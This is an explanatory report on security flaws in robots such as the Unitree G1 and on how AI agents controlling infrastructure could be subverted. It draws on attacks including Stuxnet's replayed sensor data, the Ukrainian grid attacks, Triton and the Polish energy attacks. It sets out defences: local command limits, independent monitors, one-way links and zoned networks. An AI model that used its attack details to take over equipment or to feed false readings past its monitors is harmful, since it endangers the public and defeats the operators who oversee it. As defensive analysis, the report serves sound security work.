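On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that required them to touch the hardware.

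The database has 255 records specific to robots. The group found that:

- attackers could use 167 (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user;
- 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software;
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

Of the 255 recorded robot flaws, 167 can be attacked without a login and 128 have no confirmed fix. Those counts add up to 295, so at least 40 flaws must be in both groups, and as many as 128 could be. The flaws in both groups are a sensible place for manufacturers and buyers to start.

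The figures support the argument for securing remote access first, but they don't show how many robots are vulnerable, because each record describes a flaw. The September 2025 Unitree flaw has one record that covers four models, while the three Vision 60 flaws have three records for one version of one app. A flaw in a cloud service could affect hundreds of thousands of robots and add only one record, or none if nobody registers it.

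A flaw without a confirmed fix may still have been fixed. Unitree's September firmware may well block Laflamme's attack, but an analyst who required independent confirmation would have to leave that flaw in the unconfirmed half. The figures therefore can't show whether robot makers are slower than software companies to fix flaws or just worse at announcing their fixes.

The counts also depend on which robots researchers choose to test. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A manufacturer whose humanoids cost far more, or are not on sale at all, could have just as many flaws but no records in the database. VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, has a commercial interest in the subject, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

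A count of flaws is an even poorer measure of how often criminals attack robots. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports research that found attackers had used about 1% of the flaws AI tools had discovered in all kinds of software. The share for robots could be higher or lower, and, as with cars, owners may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.

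### Checking one humanoid against each protection

The Unitree G1 is a useful humanoid to check because several independent teams have studied it. The verdicts below rely on public evidence about different versions of the robot, and Unitree may have made changes it hasn't described.

| Protection | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Absent in EDU firmware up to 1.5.2 | Wi-Fi setup and a network bridge both gave attackers a way to the locomotion computer |
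| Authentication | Absent for some internal commands in the same firmware | The network bridge accepted messages without a login |
| Limits | Unknown at the motors | Unitree's software blocked some movements on consumer models, but researchers removed the restrictions |
| Detection | Unknown | The robot sends motion data to Unitree's servers, but this doesn't show that anyone checks it for tampering |
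| Safe stop | Unknown | The published attacks don't show whether a stop works when the locomotion computer is hostile |

The robot's design failed most clearly at separation. The setup feature that handled untrusted Bluetooth messages could run commands on the same computer that moved the robot, so an attacker had no second boundary to cross. The September 2026 firmware may have closed the known routes of attack, but it didn't necessarily move the setup feature to another computer. If the feature still runs on the computer that moves the robot, another error in it could again let an attacker control the robot's movement.

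The authentication verdict needs some qualification, because the G1 used keys in several places. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes an analysis by Alias Robotics, which found that all G1s protected their configuration files with the same key. It also found that messages between the robot's sensors and motors were unencrypted, so anyone on the same local network could read them. Unencrypted messages can still carry authentication tags, so that finding alone doesn't prove an attacker could forge commands. The open bridge is stronger evidence, because it let outsiders send control messages.

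According to GCVE's *GHSA-99wf-f9rf-jh8p* (2026), an unauthorised person could also alter Unitree's firmware updates so that the robots would still trust them. As of February 2026, the problem appeared to affect all of the company's products. Nobody had then publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would have needed another route or an owner willing to install it.

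Detection is perhaps the easiest protection for Unitree to add. Alias Robotics found that the G1 already sends joint torque and motion data to servers in China without telling users, and privacy advocates have good reason to object. A monitor inside the robot could compare the same data with the movement the AI model requested, without sending it anywhere. The monitor would have to run on a separate computer from the one that controls locomotion.

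Outsiders could find out whether the G1's limits and safe stop work by running the usual hostile-computer tests on one with its owner's permission, which wouldn't require finding another flaw. They could first hang the robot from a frame, then repeat the stop test with it standing on a padded floor to see how it falls. Until someone publishes such results, people should stay far enough from a powered G1 that it can't reach them or fall on them.

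## Applying the lessons to infrastructure agents

Power stations, waterworks and large buildings have command paths much like those of cars and robots, but the paths can stretch across a region. Their actuators are pumps, valves, burners and circuit breakers. Attackers have repeatedly caused physical effects in such facilities, whereas no malicious cyberattack is known to have affected the steering or brakes of a moving car. The evidence here therefore comes from real incidents as well as demonstrations.

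### The parts of a plant

A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a repeating cycle. A *remote terminal unit* (RTU) does similar work at a distant site, such as an electrical substation, and lets a control centre operate the site. A *supervisory control and data acquisition* (SCADA) system gathers readings from many of these devices, displays them to operators and sends the operators' commands back.

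Hazardous plants also have a *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It shuts the process down, or *trips* it, when a measurement crosses a set limit. Because it measures the process itself instead of checking commands as a safety filter does, it can also respond to a danger that no command caused.

| Part of a car | Plant equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
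| Electronic control unit | PLC or RTU | Can stay in service for decades |
| Driving computer | SCADA system | People usually supervise it |
| CAN bus | Control network | Can include phone and radio links between distant sites |
| Gateway | Industrial firewall | Each site's staff or contractors configure it |
| Independent emergency braking | Safety instrumented system | Can shut down a service that other people depend on |

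### Advising, setting targets or acting directly

An AI agent at a pumping station could advise an operator to run a second pump. It could instead send the PLC a *setpoint*, a target such as a tank level of 3 metres, and leave the PLC to control the pumps to reach it. Or it could start the second pump itself.

An intruder who takes over an AI that only advises still has to get bad advice past the operator. If the AI chooses setpoints, the intruder can pick any target the PLC will accept. If the AI controls the equipment directly, the intruder can operate the equipment as fast as the PLC allows. Letting the AI choose setpoints is probably the best compromise for most plants, because the PLC keeps the fast control and engineers can test a short list of permitted values. None of these arrangements helps against an intruder who reaches the PLC by another route.

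An AI that only gives advice can still do harm, because staff who have accepted many good recommendations may not check the next one closely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that heavy reliance on AI can also erode the skills people need to run equipment by hand. Staff needed those skills in several of the incidents below.

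### Stuxnet and the recorded readings

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known case of false feedback. Control-system specialist Ralph Langner, quoted in Quotables (2018), explains that the attack code sat between the PLC's program and the signals to and from the machinery. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the process. The control-room screens and the alarm software showed normal operation, and the PLC's genuine program kept running on the false values.

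The extent of the damage is less certain. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. Up to 10% of the plant's centrifuges failed each year anyway, so staff could easily have mistaken sabotage for ordinary breakage.

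An aligned AI agent watching the same screens would have received the same recordings and probably reported that all was well. It might have noticed the loop, because real sensor noise doesn't repeat exactly every 21 seconds. A vibration sensor with its own wiring would have been a more dependable check. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that the common emphasis on anti-virus software, patches and *air gaps* (keeping a network physically separate from others) after Stuxnet reflected a failure to understand how the attack worked.

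### Ukraine's circuit breakers, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that several people opened the breakers remotely, using existing administration tools or the same type of control software the companies used. The companies believed the attackers had already obtained valid logins. As with the stolen customer account that unlocked a car, a message authentication code would not have stopped these commands.

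The attackers also tried to slow the repair by erasing computers, disabling communication devices at substations and scheduling the servers' backup power to disconnect. The US team behind the alert relied on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence, but the separate accounts and documents it gathered were consistent.

Staff restored power by going to the substations and switching to manual operation, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE. The outages lasted several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack*, from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates the effect on the national power system as low but says the affected power companies probably saw it as high or critical.

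A second attack cut power again a year later, and the utility switched to manual mode and began restoring supply within 30 minutes. According to Slowik (2018), the important change was that people worked the controls by hand in 2015, but by 2016 the attackers had written specialist knowledge into software. This would let them attack more sites with fewer experts, much as publication made the Jeep hack easier to repeat.

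An AI agent with permission to open breakers would give attackers one more login to steal. The agent should have its own account, with a cap on how many breakers it can open in an hour. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Staff can then see which account opened a breaker and suspend the agent without locking themselves out. After the 2015 attack, CISA advised planning on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

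### Triton and the last line of defence

In 2017 attackers targeted a refinery's safety system. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others installed malware called Triton on a safety system made by Schneider Electric. They allegedly designed it to let the refinery run in an unsafe state while appearing normal. No court has tested the allegations.

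When the programmer deployed the malware, it caused a fault, and the safety system responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Falling back to a safe state after an internal fault was a good design choice, but the refinery was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake. A better version of the malware might not have caused a shutdown.

A safety system needs a physical barrier against reprogramming, such as a key switch that someone has to turn at the cabinet. An AI agent should have no way to change the trip settings, even if false trips are expensive and the agent could calculate better settings. It can suggest changes to an engineer. It can also receive readings from the safety system, if they travel over a one-way link.

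### A dam in Norway

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway. Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025) reports that the gate released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack. That is 7,200 cubic metres in total. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) says the likely cause was a weak password on the valve's web-based control panel.

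Nobody was hurt, because the river could carry the extra water. The dam mainly serves fish farming, according to Water Power Magazine. PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), from Norway's police security service, describes the operation as unsophisticated, with little potential for damage, and treats the publicity as a large part of its effect. Still, the attack had a physical effect and took very little skill. People could have died if the same password had protected a dam with a campsite just downstream.

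Such attacks aren't confined to Norway. Fortune's *Pro-Russian group claims credit for biggest-ever hack on Norway government services* (2026) notes that Danish officials blamed another pro-Russian group for a "destructive attack" on a water utility in 2024.

### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 were far more ambitious. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The attacks took place during low temperatures and snowstorms.

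At the farms, the attackers damaged the RTUs in unmanned substations, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating. Unlike a driverless car, which has to brake when it loses its commands, a wind farm can usually keep running, at least for a while. Its designers should choose that behaviour deliberately and give the site its own limits on voltage and output.

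CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found several familiar weaknesses. Many sites had divided their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that separated the parts, much as Keen's researchers had reprogrammed the Tesla's gateway. Some RTUs could check the signature on new software, but nobody had turned this feature on. Companies in the sector also commonly reuse passwords across many sites. It helped that grid companies usually require these substations to communicate with them over simple serial links, an older technology that makes it harder for an intruder to move into the grid company's own network.

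The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program before it could interrupt the heating. Suspicious activity there had begun in March, so intruders may have had access for nine months.

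In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. This attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly and kept the heat on. The attackers entered through a private mobile network, a service that companies buy to keep their equipment off the public internet. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real-world attack by this route, but it found the same configuration at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad. The 2015 Jeep hack also relied on a mobile network that let an outsider's device reach the target.

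None of these accounts mentions an AI agent controlling the equipment, so they, like the car hacks, can't show whether an agent would cope better or worse than people did.

### How local controls checked Google's cooling AI

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one of the best-documented designs for an AI controller in a plant, a system that cooled several Google data centres. In 2016, the system started by recommending actions to the operators, but they found that carrying them out took too much effort, so Google and DeepMind gave it direct control.

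Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions that broke its safety rules or whose predicted effects were too uncertain. It then sent the best remaining action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, and the system switched to a neutral state automatically if the AI broke a safety limit.

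Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, even though the team had kept the AI within a narrow operating range. The local check matters most for security. An intruder who had taken over the cloud service could have sent wasteful or awkward commands, but the local system should have refused any outside its limits. The published safeguards mainly address mistakes by the AI. The developers don't explain whether someone could have changed the local limits remotely, or whether the local check used different sensors from the AI.

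In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system at a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting and measuring the results. For three months at each site, the AI and the existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The building's own management system could change any of the AI's actions before they reached the equipment.

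The team had to write down 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the conditions it had to maintain, such as temperatures. The AI could always obey the limits on its actions but couldn't guarantee the conditions, because they depended on predictions. The existing controller sometimes broke those limits too. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, which can also happen with control barrier functions. Facility managers had never needed to state their rules so precisely, and any plant that adds an AI agent should expect to do the same work.

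Sensors at these sites drifted, and the AI learned to compensate for some of the error. This helped save energy, but an AI that adapts to a faulty sensor might also adapt to a falsified one. Luo and colleagues also retrained the model daily on the newest data, so an attacker who changed readings gradually might have influenced what it learned. They did not test this. A separate monitor with a fixed model would be harder to mislead in this way.

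Researchers disagree about how far such control has spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work with the building-management company Trane as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a better public source. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) accepts Google's system as an example and adds others at four coal-fired power stations in China and at the sites of the telecoms company TELUS. The dispute is about how the AI learned, which does not affect a local check on its commands.

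### The joint government guidance

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and asks operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a simpler tool would do, assign responsibility for the AI, and build in oversight and fallbacks. Several of its recommendations directly protect the command path:

- The plant should push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in.
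- Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Buyers should ask whether a product can work on site without a constant internet connection, and should be able to switch its AI features off.

The first recommendation suits an AI that only advises, because it can work entirely from exported data. An agent that sends setpoints also needs a route back into the control system, and that route needs the strictest checks. This issue will come up more often as companies connect old equipment. Computer Weekly reports that Norwegian petroleum companies already feed operational data to AI, although recorded incidents in oil and gas remain relatively few.

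The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because they can be unreliable and invent information. Models have improved quickly in the year since, so this reason may become weaker. Even with a perfect model, the plants would still need a separate safety system to protect against an intruder who alters the model's commands.

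Human approval adds almost no protection if the person approving an AI's recommendation sees the same falsified data as the AI. Operators were supervising the process at Natanz, but their screens showed false data. The agencies partly address this by recommending that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. They also warn that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

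### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control, helps operators decide where such protections belong. Operators divide the plant into *zones* of equipment with the same security needs and group the connections between zones into *conduits*. They then assess the risk to each zone and conduit and set a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against a deliberate attack with simple means, level 3 against a sophisticated attack by people who know industrial systems, and level 4 against a similar attack with extensive resources. The Norwegian dam would have needed only level 2 to resist its attackers, but resisting Triton would probably have required level 4.

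A waterworks with an AI agent might use these zones:

| Zone | Contents | What it may send to other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Office computers, billing | Demand forecasts to the agent |
| AI agent | The model and its tools | Setpoints from a fixed list to the control zone |
| Control | SCADA system and PLCs | Readings to the agent and the business zone |
| Safety | Trip sensors, logic and valves | Its status to the control zone, over a one-way link |
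| Remote maintenance | Contractors' connections | Nothing, until an operator opens a session |

The method resembles the segmentation of a car's network, with firewalls as the gateways. It also makes operators treat each connection as something to protect. A private mobile network, for example, is a conduit, so someone has to specify which devices on it may communicate. Doing so could have exposed the configuration error at the second Polish plant.

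The agent's zone needs nearly as high a target security level as the control zone, because whoever takes over the agent can choose the plant's setpoints. Operators also have to protect the firewalls' administration accounts, as the attack on the Polish farms showed.

### How long a tank gives you

Plants often have one large advantage over cars, which is time. Suppose a waterworks tank has a surface area of 100 m², and an attacker opens its inlet so that 0.2 m³ more water flows in each second than flows out. The level rises at

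0.2 / 100 = 0.002 metres per second

or 2 millimetres a second. If the safety system trips when the water is 1 metre below the rim, 1 / 0.002 = 500 seconds remain before the tank overflows. A car that turned as hard as its safety filter allowed could leave its lane in about 0.75 seconds, so the tank gives its defenders more than 600 times as long.

If the inlet valve closes steadily over two minutes after the trip, the water rises by at most another 12 centimetres. If the valve sticks, more than six minutes remain for someone on site to close another by hand. Even a slow AI model could help. The slowest model in *DrivingBench* typically took 22 seconds to issue a new command, during which the water would rise by less than 5 centimetres. An agent that acts only every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, might have only one chance to act. If the level passed the trip point immediately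 after a reading, the next reading would come with only 200 seconds left.

The extra time is useful only if someone knows about the problem. The hackers at Bremanger had four hours, nearly 29 times as long as the tank takes to overflow. An attacker who falsifies the level reading could hide the problem for all 500 seconds. A monitor can check the level reading against the flow meter readings, as in the residual tests used on vehicles. If inflow exceeds outflow by 0.2 m³ a second, the water should rise by 12 centimetres in a minute, so a level reading that stays flat means one of the instruments is wrong. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve is better because it doesn't depend on the network, the PLC or the agent.

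Other equipment leaves much less time to respond. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and a turbine that suddenly loses its load can speed up dangerously within seconds. Engineers should calculate this time for each hazard before deciding whether a person, an AI agent or only an automatic trip can act fast enough.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Much plant equipment is too old to support the protections that a new car can have. A 25-year-old PLC may be unable to check an authentication tag or a software signature. Engineers can put a small device in front of it that checks each command and passes on only the genuine ones. The cable between the device and the PLC stays unprotected, so it should be short and inside a locked cabinet.

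Updates are slower too. A car can install new software overnight, but a refinery that runs continuously may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which could be a year or more away. In the meantime, operators can close the connection that exposes the flaw. They also need spare equipment to test the update on before they install it.

Stopping is also harder to justify. If the large Polish plant had shut down at the first sign of intruders, almost half a million customers could have lost their heating in midwinter. A safety system should still trip the plant when a boiler is about to burst. If operators only suspect tampering, they can usually disconnect the AI agent and the remote links and run the plant locally, but this requires enough trained people on site, and the substations in the Polish attack had none.

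Nobody can recall a country's wind farms the way a carmaker can recall every vehicle of a model, because the owner, a maintenance contractor, the equipment maker, the mobile carrier and the grid company may each control part of one farm's command path. CERT Polska can publish recommendations about private mobile networks, but every organisation that uses such a network has to check its own configuration.

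An AI agent that coordinates many sites could make this arrangement more efficient but also more fragile. Each site should therefore enforce its own limits on the agent's commands. The grid company should also cap how much generation one agent can switch off at once, keeping it below what the grid's reserves can replace. The combined generation of the 30 Polish farms was apparently below that level in December 2025, but the generation of 300 farms controlled by one agent might exceed it.
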